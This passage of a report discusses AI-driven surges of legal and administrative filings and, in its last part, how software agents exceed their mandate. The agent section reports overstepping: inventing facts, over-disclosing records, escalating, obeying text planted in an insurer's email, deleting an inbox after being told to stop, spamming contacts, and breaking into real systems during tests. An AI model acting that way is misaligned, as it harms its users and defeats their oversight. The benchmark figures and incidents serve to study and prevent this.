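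The member states moved in that direction. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated June 22, would require the company to show an abusive intention. It drops the lower standard of proof and the passage on overly broad requests, and notes that repeated requests are not automatically excessive. It also extends this idea of abuse to complaints made to regulators.

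This seems a better rule than the Commission's, because it targets people like the newsletter subscriber without requiring everyone else to justify their reasons. But the draft also lists using a right with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure" as an example of abuse. This is more worrying, because a company facing a lawsuit could say it about almost any request for evidence.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament should have its own position in February. A draft report by two parliamentary committees largely preserves the existing safeguards for people's data rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded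 in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Negotiations between the EU institutions can start only after Parliament agrees on its position, so for now companies must follow the current Article 12(5) and the two judgments.

### California, British public bodies and the courts

California's privacy act uses almost the same words as the GDPR. A business may charge a reasonable fee or refuse if a consumer's requests are manifestly unfounded or excessive, and it has to prove that they are. A business also doesn't have to give the same consumer a copy of their data more than twice in 12 months. Software that asked a supermarket for Ana's data every month would reach that limit in two months, but her requests to other companies don't count toward it.

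British freedom-of-information law gives more weight to the burden on the recipient. Anyone may ask a public authority for information it has on record, but the authority may refuse a request that is *vexatious* or that substantially repeats the same person's earlier request without a reasonable interval. The leading case, *Dransfield*, concerned a man who asked Devon County Council about lightning protection on a footbridge. The request was short and polite, but a tribunal found it vexatious because of his long and difficult correspondence with the council. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2015. The tribunal suggested considering the burden on the authority, the requester's motive, the value of the request, and any harassment of staff.

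A British authority can therefore argue that a freedom-of-information request would take too much work relative to its value, but an EU regulator can't use that argument against a complaint. The difference seems reasonable, because people who complain to a regulator usually want it to stop a violation of their own rights, while freedom-of-information requests often serve curiosity or public debate.

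Courts can impose the most severe restriction, but only after a person has repeatedly brought bad cases. In California, a judge can order someone to get permission before filing another case in the state's courts. One ground for the order is that the person has lost at least five cases in seven years without a lawyer, not counting small claims. In England and Wales, a judge can make a similar order against someone who keeps bringing claims or applications that are totally without merit.

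These orders depend on failed filings rather than the total number, and they still allow a person to bring a good case. Software makes it easier to become subject to one. Someone who believes a chatbot that overstates their chances could file five hopeless lawsuits in a month, and might then need a judge's permission to file a sound one.

### Bulk notices under Daniel's Law

A New Jersey dispute involves a company that sends notices for thousands of people. In 2020, a man who had once had a case before federal judge Esther Salas found her home address online and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. New Jersey responded with Daniel's Law, according to Porzio, Bromberg & Newman (2026), the law firm representing the company that sends the notices. Under the law, judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families can tell a business to stop disclosing their home addresses and unpublished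 phone numbers.

That company, Atlas Data Privacy, finds businesses that share its subscribers' details and sends them notices. About 19,000 people have subscribed, according to a federal appeals court's summary of the case published by New Jersey Courts. They pay a fee and transfer their legal claims to Atlas, which shares any damages with them. Atlas says many businesses did not comply within the ten days the law allows. It filed more than 150 lawsuits in January and February 2024 alone, according to another article on Mondaq.

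The law sets minimum damages of $1,000 for each violation, so a business that ignored one notice for each of 19,000 subscribers could owe $19 million.

The companies argued that the law violates the free speech protection in the US Constitution's First Amendment. They said it restricts speech because of its content, which courts rarely allow, and could punish a business that was not at fault. The federal trial judge upheld the law in November 2024, but only after interpreting it to require negligence. The data brokers appealed, arguing that the judge had in effect rewritten the law (Maher, 2025, *NJ Judicial Privacy Law Is Unconstitutional, 3rd Circ. Told*).

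The appeals court, the Third Circuit, asked New Jersey's Supreme Court what the law requires. Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel’s Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026) reports that the state court answered on August 12 that a business can be liable whatever its state of mind. The law firm Klein Moynihan Turco reads the ruling more narrowly, as covering liability for actual damages. Under either reading, the trial judge's interpretation no longer holds, and the appeals court has to assess a stricter law than the one the judge upheld. The Third Circuit had not decided the constitutional question when the state court ruled.

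Atlas won a separate challenge in April 2026, when a federal court in New Jersey held that Daniel's Law is constitutional as applied to fundraising organizations, even though it regulates political speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026).

Both constitutional objections would apply even to a single handwritten notice, but liability without fault is much harsher when notices arrive in bulk. If a business received 19,000 notices and its spam filter caught 20 of them, it could be liable to those 20 people even if it had been careful. Starting the deadline only when the business confirms receipt would be unfair to the officials, because the business could stay silent and the deadline would never start. A standard address for notices, with automatic receipts, would protect both sides better.

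### Ten thousand people, one program

Suppose 10,000 people each send one valid request to the same recipient through the same software, and each of them really wants an answer. Most of these rules don't allow the recipient to count the requests together:

| Rule | What can justify refusal | Can it count different people's requests together? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, requests to companies | Manifestly unfounded or excessive requests | No |
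| GDPR, complaints to regulators | The same, but a high number needs proof of abusive intention | No, because the intention must be the complainant's own |
| California privacy act | Manifestly unfounded or excessive requests, or a third copy within 12 months | No |
| UK freedom of information, vexatious requests | A request that is an improper use of the right | Sometimes, if people act together to disrupt the authority |
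| UK freedom of information, cost limit | Work above a fixed cost | Yes, if people seem to be acting together or in a campaign |
| Orders against vexatious litigants | Repeated meritless cases | No |

In practice, a regulator cannot treat 10,000 complaints from different people as collectively excessive, because the Austrian judgment requires it to show that the person who complained had an abusive intention. Without that judgment, a regulator could argue the point from the wording of the GDPR. Article 57(4) refers only to "requests", whereas Article 12(5) refers to requests "from a data subject", which means one person.

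A recipient may still be able to consider the total number of requests when deciding how quickly to answer. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a temporary surge of access requests, for example after unusual publicity, can justify using the two extra months that the GDPR allows. The UK regulator's guidance is stricter and lets the recipient consider only the number of requests from the same individual.

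The British cost limit does allow a local council to refuse a freedom-of-information request if finding the information would cost more than £450, or 18 hours of work under the rules. The council may add together the costs of requests for the same or similar information that arrive within 60 working days, if the requesters appear to be acting together or as part of a campaign. If 10,000 residents each asked for the repair records of their own street, and each search took 15 minutes, the searches would take 2,500 hours in total, and the council would exceed its limit at the 73rd request.

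Using the same program shouldn't be enough to show that people are acting in concert, any more than using the same word processor. The case that they are is stronger if the program suggested the question to all of them. Whether they knew about one another also matters, but the council can rarely tell that from the requests.

Adding up different people's requests makes some sense for public information, because the council can publish all the repair records once and refer everyone to them. Personal data is different because a company that answers one person and refuses 9,999 others has told those others nothing about their own data.

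A rule that let recipients refuse such requests as a group would also favor companies that violate more people's rights. A company that ignores 10,000 people's rights will attract more complaints than one that ignores ten people's, so it would find it easier to get them dismissed. And each person's right would depend on how many other people had used the same software around the same time.

The best argument for counting requests together is that they may overwhelm a small recipient that has done nothing wrong. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 access requests would occupy one full-time employee for more than a year. That workload justifies giving the recipient more time and a common procedure, such as one standard reply to the questions everyone asked with each person's data attached, but it doesn't justify refusing valid requests.

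The answer should be different if the software's provider runs the newsletter scheme on a large scale. Suppose the provider signs 10,000 users up for an optician's newsletter, requests their data, and demands €1,000 for each late reply, or €10 million in total. The users may think they have joined an ordinary privacy service, so the optician could lose every case if it had to prove that each user intended abuse. It should be able to use the provider's pattern of conduct as evidence against all the compensation claims. It should still give a copy of the data to any user who confirms that they want one.

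## Which measures reduce the load, and whom do they shut out?

Fees are the quickest way to reduce filings, but they deter people whose claims are valid but small. Grouping similar cases can save as much work without turning anyone away, but only if many people have the same problem. Most other measures help less or take years to set up.

Governments have mostly made small changes so far. Schmitz and colleagues found an explicit response in 56% of their 84 cases. Governments added friction, meaning they made filing take more money, time or effort, in 14 cases. They redesigned the service in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21. The redesigns were all minor; one example is a South Korean service that checks whether case numbers are genuine.

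The researchers expect friction to stop most surges, because it worked in earlier ones and an office can add it during a surge. But friction most deters people who are poorer, less digitally skilled or otherwise vulnerable. The researchers didn't measure how well any of the responses worked, so the best evidence comes from individual cases.

### A fee for representatives in the United Kingdom

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms. Consumers can use it for free, but many hire a claims company or law firm. According to the Service, these representatives brought about 103,000 of the 220,000 complaints it received between April and December 2024.

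On April 1, 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. If they won, they got £175 back, which reduced the fee to £75. *Charging professional representatives*, the service's review of the first year, gives two reasons for the fee: firms that use the service commercially should help pay for it, and a fee would encourage them to check a case before sending it.

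The review gives these results, which leave out complaints about motor-finance commissions:

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| Share of these that succeeded | 25% | 37% |
| Share of these that clients or representatives abandoned | 19% | 1% |
| Cases directly from consumers | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Share of these that succeeded | 35% | 30% |

Represented cases fell by 92%, and the remaining cases were stronger. But the fee probably also kept out many valid cases. If the success rates apply to all the cases in each year, successful represented cases fell from about 21,000 to 2,600. Consumers who filed directly didn't make up the difference, because their successful cases also fell slightly, from about 55,000 to 53,000.

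These estimates are rough because the success rates for 2025/26 cover only cases resolved in the first nine months, and some representatives may have rushed to file before the fee began, which would have inflated the number of cases in the earlier year.

The fee discourages lower-value cases. Suppose a representative takes 30% of any compensation and wins 37% of its cases. Once it has used up its free cases, it pays £75 for each case it wins and £250 for each it loses, an average of about £185. It needs an average claim of about £1,670 to cover the fees. Representatives told the service that they had dropped lower-value cases.

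The service found no evidence that the fee had reduced access to justice. In its surveys, the share of users from lower social grades rose from 41% to 49%. But the surveys seem to include anyone who has ever complained to the service, so they are weak evidence about who stopped complaining in 2025.

The fee also doesn't apply to people who use AI to write their own complaints, so Ana would pay nothing if she lived in London and used the software herself. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a blog on financial regulation, reports from a small early sample that AI probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to the service's initial assessments. Financial firms haven't seen a similar fall in the complaints they receive directly, so the fee has reduced the ombudsman's load more than theirs.

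Since April 2026, most representatives have paid only when a case closes, and a £2,000 annual allowance has replaced the ten free cases. Paying later helps small firms with little cash, but a representative still risks losing money on a small claim.

### A proposed fee for Australian information requests

In September 2025 Australia's government introduced a bill that would have allowed fees for freedom-of-information requests, with waivers for financial hardship. The Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, part of a Senate committee's report on the bill, says the government wanted fees broadly in line with the A$30 to A$57.65 that most Australian states and territories charge. Requests for one's own personal information would have remained free.

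The A$50 fee would have raised very little money. Australian Senate Hansard (2026) records that agencies received 43,456 requests in 2024–25 and that processing them cost almost A$100 million. About 74% of requests were for personal information. Charging the fee on the rest would have raised at most A$565,000, less than 1% of the processing cost, so the government could have saved a significant amount only if the fee discouraged requests.

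Critics expected the fee for freedom of information requests to discourage freelance journalists, who may need dozens of requests for one investigation, but not large companies or foreign governments, which can easily pay. Ministers had blamed AI bots for some of the requests, but departments couldn't provide figures when senators asked, according to The Nightly's *Labor’s blame of ‘AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs’ for FOI attack*.

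The evidence of an organized campaign was better at eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, where requests rose 2,288% in a single year. eSafety said many came from people who wanted to divert its resources, and most came through one website. A fee of A$50 would probably have stopped much of that campaign.

The government withdrew the bill on March 5, 2026, because it lacked enough support in the Senate. Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) lists it as "Not Proceeding". The minister said the government would bring reforms back, but no replacement bill seems to have followed.

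### Identity checks and a cap per person

A cap limits how many filings one person can make in a given period. To enforce it, an office has to know which filings come from the same person. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the services most at risk, because a computer can then apply the cap automatically and fill in details the government already has.

Scrapbox's *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (2025), a page of notes on a newspaper report, says 46 people sent 3,940 comments on Japan's national energy plan, about a tenth of the total. The ministry believed they had used AI. A cap of ten comments per person would have cut their total to 460, but the number of comments overall by only about 9%. A cap does even less when thousands of people use a chatbot to file once each.

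The comment form encouraged repeated filings. Kiko Network (2025), a Japanese climate group, told people that each form could contain only one opinion, but that they could submit as many forms as they liked anonymously. Someone with five objections had to file five times, so a strict cap on filings would have penalized people for following the instructions.

Such checks exclude people without a digital identity and people with good reason to stay anonymous. CNIC's *Government's alarming revision of the public comment system* (2025), a statement by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, gives the example of a government employee who opposes a government policy. Australia's bill would have banned anonymous information requests, and media organizations raised the same concern about whistleblowers. The government then amended the bill so that a journalist, lawyer or friend could request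 non-personal information without naming the person who wanted it.

A cap can also exclude someone with many valid complaints, such as a person whose requests 77 companies have ignored. An office could reduce this problem by letting people exceed the cap if they explain why each filing is necessary.

### Blocking submissions and closing channels

Japanese authorities also blocked some submissions to the energy consultation by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. This takes little preparation, but everyone in an office or a student residence may share one address, so a block on one prolific sender can stop the others too. That sender can often get around the block by switching to another connection.

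Tests meant to tell people from robots have a similar weakness. Australia's information commissioner suggests that agencies could add one to their online request forms, but requesters there don't have to use the form. Schmitz and colleagues also note that such tests no longer reliably identify humans. As AI improves, the tests may stop more people than programs.

An office can also close its website to filings and require a letter or a visit. Software can't attend an appointment, so requiring visits should work well against automated filing. But this requirement also shuts out many people with disabilities, people who live far away and people who can't leave work during office hours. Some of these people benefit most from AI. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that chatbots can help some vulnerable and neurodivergent consumers explain their complaints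 more clearly.

### Length limits and structured forms

Longer or more complex filings are the most common problem in the 84 cases, and fees and caps don't directly make filings shorter. A structured form can help by having separate fields for what happened, when it happened and what the person wants. Software can then check that the answers are complete before anyone reads them.

The British ombudsman introduced such a form for representatives at the same time as its fee. The form requires the information staff need to investigate a case, so it may partly explain the better success rate. The review can't separate the form's effect from the fee's.

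A badly designed length limit can increase the number of filings. Japan's comment website allows 6,000 characters per submission, according to CNIC, and the documents under consultation may run to hundreds of pages, so people with detailed objections sometimes have to split them across several submissions. It would be better to limit only the summary's length and let people attach evidence separately.

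Forms shut out people whose problem doesn't fit the available boxes. An "other" box helps if someone reads it. Compared with a fee, a clear form is still a small burden on an honest filer. People can use AI to shorten a text as easily as to lengthen it.

### Answering similar filings together

When many filings make the same point, an office can consider it once and send everyone the same answer. In 2025 Japan's government received 207,000 comments on plans to reuse contaminated soil, and 96% had matching wording, according to news reports that CNIC cites. Grouping the matching comments would have left staff about 8,300 others to read individually.

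Grouping can also make a surge look less alarming. RadicalxChange, an organization that promotes new forms of democratic participation, describes a dispute over a Sydney go-kart track in *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. Supporters used AI to help write 3,682 submissions, more than four times the city's previous record. The operator said the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. At 240 words per minute, reading them all would take about 24 hours. Staff could feasibly read every submission, though analyzing and answering them would take longer.

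RadicalxChange wants legislators to use software that looks for positions with support from people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters that say the same thing would count as one view, so sending more would achieve nothing. A campaign would have to invent people who agree on its point but disagree on everything else, which is harder.

CNIC objects that a simple "yes" or "no" is also a meaningful opinion, and that a large number of comments shows public interest. That is a fair reason to publish the count, although the people who answer a consultation aren't a representative sample. The agency should also answer respondents' arguments. Schmitz and colleagues found that authorities in Germany and Japan had dismissed consultation responses in batches, which saves time but may leave a good argument unanswered.

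Individual complaints are harder to group because two people with the same complaint about a bank may have different contracts. An office should let people explain why their case is different before it applies a common decision to them.

Fixing the cause of complaints reduces the load most. mySociety is a British organization that builds websites for dealing with government. Its paper *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* recommends turning individual complaints into collective solutions. If 600 people complain that one company ignores access requests, a regulator with the necessary powers could order the company to answer every request, including those from people who never complained. Unlike a fee or a cap, this helps people who don't know how to file a complaint.

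### AI in processing

AI tools were the most common of the three types of response that Schmitz and colleagues counted. For example, British planning authorities used them to analyze opinions in public comments, and Brazil used them to detect fake medical certificates. Most of the tools handle a single step, and staff do the rest.

According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026), the European Ombudsman hired an AI officer and set up a task force across its departments, partly to reduce complaints about matters outside its remit. The office is also considering AI for tasks such as summarizing long documents, but it doesn't let AI make decisions. That division seems sensible, though a summary that omits an important fact can still affect a decision.

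AI processing doesn't deter anyone from filing, but it can treat people unfairly after they file. Software may misread an unusual or poorly written filing, and the person who filed it may not know why they lost. Many countries also restrict automated government decisions. An office that uses AI for triage should therefore have staff check a random sample of the filings the software rejects or puts at the back of the queue.

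### Acting without an application

Some filings are unnecessary because the government already has the information it needs. *When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research organization TNO and Schmitz, suggests paying some benefits automatically to everyone who qualifies. This removes the application and reaches people who would never have applied. California's deletion platform still requires a request, but one request replaces hundreds.

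Australia could do something similar with personal information. Several agencies told the Senate committee that they supported giving people their own records outside the freedom-of-information system. Staff would still have to find and check sensitive files, but people could get routine records through a simple online account. In the Senate debate, an opponent of the fee called for a searchable public database, so that people wouldn't need to request information the government could already publish.

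Automatic payment can miss people whose records are wrong or incomplete, so those people still need a way to apply. It may also cost more, because governments often budget for only some eligible people to claim. And it can't replace appeals or complaints, since officials don't know what someone objects to until that person tells them.

### Choosing openly who goes first

If an office still can't handle every filing promptly, mySociety recommends that the office state its criteria for setting priorities. The UK Information Commissioner's Office considers public benefit when it prioritizes complaints about freedom-of-information requests. The British Academy, which funds research, chooses partly at random among grant applications that score above a threshold.

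Published criteria are fairer than a complicated procedure that favors whoever has the most time or money. People can challenge a published rule, but they may not notice when a confusing website keeps others out. Software can learn the criteria too, though, and may soon claim a large public benefit in every complaint. Random selection is harder to manipulate, but it suits grants better than legal rights, because an office that must decide every valid complaint can use it only to set the order.

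### A year with 1,500 cases a month

A hypothetical office can decide 1,000 cases a month but receives 1,500. It starts the year with no backlog, and each case takes the same amount of work. If nothing changes, the backlog grows by 500 cases a month and reaches 6,000 after a year.

Suppose the office could choose one of these measures:

- **Fee:** a fee deters 30% of filings.
- **Cap:** each month, 1,050 people file once and 50 people file nine times each. The office allows three filings per person, and people drop the rest.
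- **Grouping:** 600 of the monthly filings concern the same problem. Handling them together takes a tenth of the usual work per filing.

| Measure | Monthly work, in ordinary cases | Backlog after 12 months | Filings kept out in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Fee | 1,050 | 600 | 5,400 |
| Cap | 1,200 | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| Grouping | 960 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping works best here because so many filings are alike. It prevents a backlog only if at least 556 filings a month are similar. With only 300, the backlog would reach 2,760, which is larger than under the cap.

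The fee would have to deter a third of filings to prevent a backlog. Even a cap of one filing per person wouldn't be enough, because 1,100 people file each month, which is more than can be processed. AI could also prevent a backlog if it cut the work per case by a third without causing more errors.

The measures also shut out different people. If 40% of the filings kept out were valid, the fee would stop 2,160 valid claims in a year, mostly from people with little money or little at stake. The cap would stop 1,440, all from the 50 people each month who file most often. With no measure in place, someone filing at the end of the year would wait about six months for a decision, and some people would give up or need the money sooner.

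The office could combine the measures by grouping filings where possible, capping the most frequent filers while allowing exceptions, and charging only commercial representatives. A refundable fee would deter fewer people with strong cases, but it would still exclude anyone who can't pay in advance.

### When both sides use AI

AI filing and AI processing could each increase the other. An office that receives more filings buys software to read them. If it then answers faster, more people file. The office relies more heavily on its software, and filers' software adapts to the wording that gets better results. People who write without AI may then lose out even if their claims are just as good.

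The risk is greatest when one side can win only if the other loses. mySociety gives the example of planning disputes, where developers and objectors can each use AI to produce more text without improving the decision. The same could happen between Ana and her insurer if its software wrote a long refusal and hers wrote a longer appeal.

Evidence supports only parts of this cycle. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments introduced AI tools in response to AI-assisted filings. At the British ombudsman, some people use AI to answer an initial assessment, and staff then have to check the answer and consider whether to escalate the case. But no study seems to have shown that AI processing itself led to more filings.

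An office can weaken the cycle by making extra text less useful. It can ask for specific evidence, limit the number of replies, and tell the person which fact would change the decision. If Ana's insurer told her that only a letter from her doctor was missing, she would have little reason to have her software write 20 more pages.

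## How do agents exceed their mandate, and what prevents it?

A software agent can exceed its mandate even when no one is attacking it, often by taking an extra step that seems useful. The best protection is probably a short written mandate whose limits ordinary software enforces. Asking the user to approve every step is less effective than it sounds, because people approve nearly everything.

### Seven ways to overstep in one appeal

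Suppose Ana's insurer has refused to pay for her knee surgery and she tells her software to appeal. The software could overstep in at least seven ways:

- It reads a vague instruction too broadly. Ana writes "sort out my problem with the insurer", and the software also disputes two older denials that she had accepted.
- It invents a missing fact. The form asks when her knee pain began, and the software guesses a date.
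- It discloses too much. It attaches her whole medical history, including a therapist's notes, when her surgeon's letter would have been enough.
- It escalates. The insurer is slow to answer, so the software complains to the state regulator or threatens a lawsuit.
- It settles. The insurer offers 60% of the bill, and the software accepts.
- It carries on after she has changed her mind. Ana drops the appeal in the evening, but a message already in the queue goes out the next morning.
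- It obeys text planted in a reply. An email that seems to come from the insurer tells "the assistant handling this case" to send her bank details to a new address.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its AI coding tool, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be too eager to help, make an honest mistake, follow planted instructions (*prompt injection*), or pursue a goal of its own. The first two are enough to explain most of the items on Ana's list.

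The article's examples resemble Ana's. One user asked the tool to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and it tried to delete versions on a shared server when the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another said "cancel my job", and the tool picked the job with the most similar name. Software with access to Ana's insurance account could pick the wrong claim in the same way.

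Disclosure is easy to get wrong because the software may need to read more than it should send. Zhou and Zhang treat reading and sending as separate permissions. Ana's software might search her whole medical file to find the pages about her knee, but that doesn't entitle it to send the insurer the rest.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

There seems to be no well-documented case yet of an agent overstepping in a real legal dispute. The best first-hand accounts of agents overstepping come from people who gave one access to their messages.

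In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, told the agent OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" on her email, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She says in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. A screenshot shows it continuing after she wrote "Stop don't do anything".

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* gives the likely cause of the deletions. Yue's inbox was so large that the agent shortened its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. But when she asked about the instruction, the agent replied that it remembered and had violated it. The two explanations don't fit together well, so an agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence.

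The same month, Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported that a software engineer's agent had sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and had also messaged random contacts.

Agents can also ignore signs that they should stop. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests after discounting evidence that the systems weren't simulated.

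### How often agents overstep in tests

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and built 286 tasks from them. In one, a user wants to know why some code doesn't work and lets the agent consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there under the user's name. The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three programs that let a model use tools, for a total of 6,864 runs.

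The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The rate was 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and program, and 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Completed runs were about as likely as the rest to include a forbidden action (19.1%).

The one-in-five rate may overstate how often everyday errands go wrong, because the tasks imitate known failures and each puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. The test could also miss some overstepping, because the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance and limited each run to five minutes. An insurance appeal can take weeks, which gives an instruction more time to go out of date.

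In 87 pairs of tasks that differed mainly in the kind of pressure applied, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction. Ordinary pressure included unclear wording, an outdated instruction, and a person without authority who made the extra step sound reasonable. A friendly claims handler could make such a step sound reasonable without meaning any harm.

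Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. This is weaker evidence for asking than it seems, because the "user" was another AI model instructed to refuse every forbidden proposal, and real people are much less strict.

Models also stop to ask less often than their own judgments suggest they should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios with a proposed action and had them choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The models then had to carry out 48 of the same scenarios with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when acting, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the study can't identify the cause.

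When judging, the models chose to go ahead less often if an action could not be undone, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result had little effect. This is worrying for filings, which always go to somebody else.

The models did far better with explicit rules. Three of them applied written policies with 97% to 100% accuracy. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in another benchmark, which covers 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, according to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

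Ana should therefore write her limits down. But the same result suggests that agents follow stated limits and don't infer unstated ones, so her agent may cross a limit she didn't think to write down. Yue's case shows that a written limit can also be lost from the agent's memory, which is a reason to store it outside that memory.

### Limits on resources and limits on tasks

South and colleagues distinguish limits on an agent's *resources* from limits on its *tasks*. Resource limits restrict which files, accounts and tools the agent can use, as in "Open only the folder called Knee", while task limits restrict what it may do with them, as in "Don't threaten anyone".

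Ordinary software can enforce a resource limit. If Ana's agent has no access to her therapist's notes, it can't send them to anyone, even if it makes a mistake or follows a planted message. South and colleagues therefore want agents to be constrained mainly by resource limits, with plain-language task limits as additional guidance. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter arrangement in which a separate program keeps the passwords and performs an operation only if it matches what the user approved.

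For an appeal, the most useful resource limit may be on where the agent can send messages. If its mail tool accepts only the insurer's appeals address, the agent can't complain to the regulator or send bank details to a stranger. But it can still accept a bad settlement, because the acceptance would go to the same address as the appeal. Resource limits can't distinguish between messages that use the same channel and differ only in content.

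A permission can also be correct but too broad for the job. Several software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said their agents had done more than expected while staying inside their permitted workspace. The study also notes that agents look for another way to do a task after being refused permission. If Ana refuses to let her agent upload an X-ray, it might email the X-ray instead, so a refusal has to cover the result as well as the method.

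### Turning plain language into rules

Few people would write such limits in a form a computer can enforce. South and colleagues suggest that users describe the limits in ordinary words, have a language model translate them into precise rules, and check the rules before they take effect. In their example, a user lets an agent work on the folders for one project but keeps it out of financial folders. The model finds the folders that fit each description and writes a rule for them.

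Ana might write, "Use my records about the knee, but nothing private." The software could turn this into a list of nine documents to share and 40 to withhold. Ana can check the list in a minute or two and might notice that one of the nine mentions her antidepressants.

South and colleagues warn that users may overlook small errors in a model's translation of their instructions into rules, and that long rules are harder to check. A rule can also go out of date when new documents arrive, and planted text might cause the model to write a rule that allows too much.

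Even a simple instruction can leave room for disagreement about what it permits. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user asked the agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The agent also included the venue, city and ticket category. A human checker judged that it had overstepped, but the AI judge disagreed. Software could reduce such surprises by showing Ana the rules with a few test cases, such as "This would let me tell the insurer which medicines you take. Is that right?"

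### Why approval is weaker than it looks

Requiring the person's approval before the agent sends anything is the most obvious safeguard, and for a sworn statement it is unavoidable. But people stop reading the requests they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone proves little. However, the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

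Anthropic used these results to promote an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and Ana would presumably read a letter about her own surgery more carefully. The decline over a session is harder to explain by that difference, and it would matter for someone approving 200 opt-outs one at a time.

People outside the software industry do somewhat better, but not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants blocked 60% of these when they had to approve every action, and 54% when a model decided which actions to show them.

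A third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Their "never" rules blocked everything they covered.

Some of those approvals were probably sincere. Everyone in the third group whom the assistant asked let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers would like. Pochampally's human annotators accepted 8 of 12 actions that went beyond the instruction. "Ask" is appealing because an extra step can be welcome, but "never" is safer for a step that Ana is sure she doesn't want the software to take.

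The approval screen matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent run everything without asking them. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action sometimes doesn't contain the information a person needs to judge it. "Send this letter to the insurer?" looks harmless unless Ana knows that the letter will use up her only internal appeal. The screen should show this, along with the recipient, the attachments and any fact that didn't come from her documents.

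A single "OK" button isn't enough for every question. In Pochampally's study, the model acted 97.5% of the time after a plain "yes" to a simple request for permission, but only a third of the time after a plain "yes" to a question about timing. If the software asks whether to send the appeal now or wait for the surgeon's letter, Ana needs a separate button for each option.

People may pay more attention when they are asked to approve fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they do seem to have read it. Ana could give just two approvals, one for the list of 200 companies and one for the final text of the appeal.

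A provider can also test whether people are reading what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the user notices. Ana's software could show her a draft with the wrong claim number and, if she approved it, ask her to look again. This would get tiresome for one appeal, but it would suit a filing service whose staff approve hundreds of appeals a day. The service would have to make sure the faulty draft could never go out.

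Software can take over some of the checking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that when commercial agents don't ask for permission repeatedly, they often rely on an AI reviewer that users have little control over. These reviewers make mistakes too. When Anthropic tried its reviewer on 52 real cases of overeager behavior, it missed 17%, or about nine. In those cases, it had usually recognized the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as consent. If Ana wrote "do whatever it takes", a reviewer might treat that as consent to threaten a lawsuit.

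### Caps, expiry dates, logs and delays

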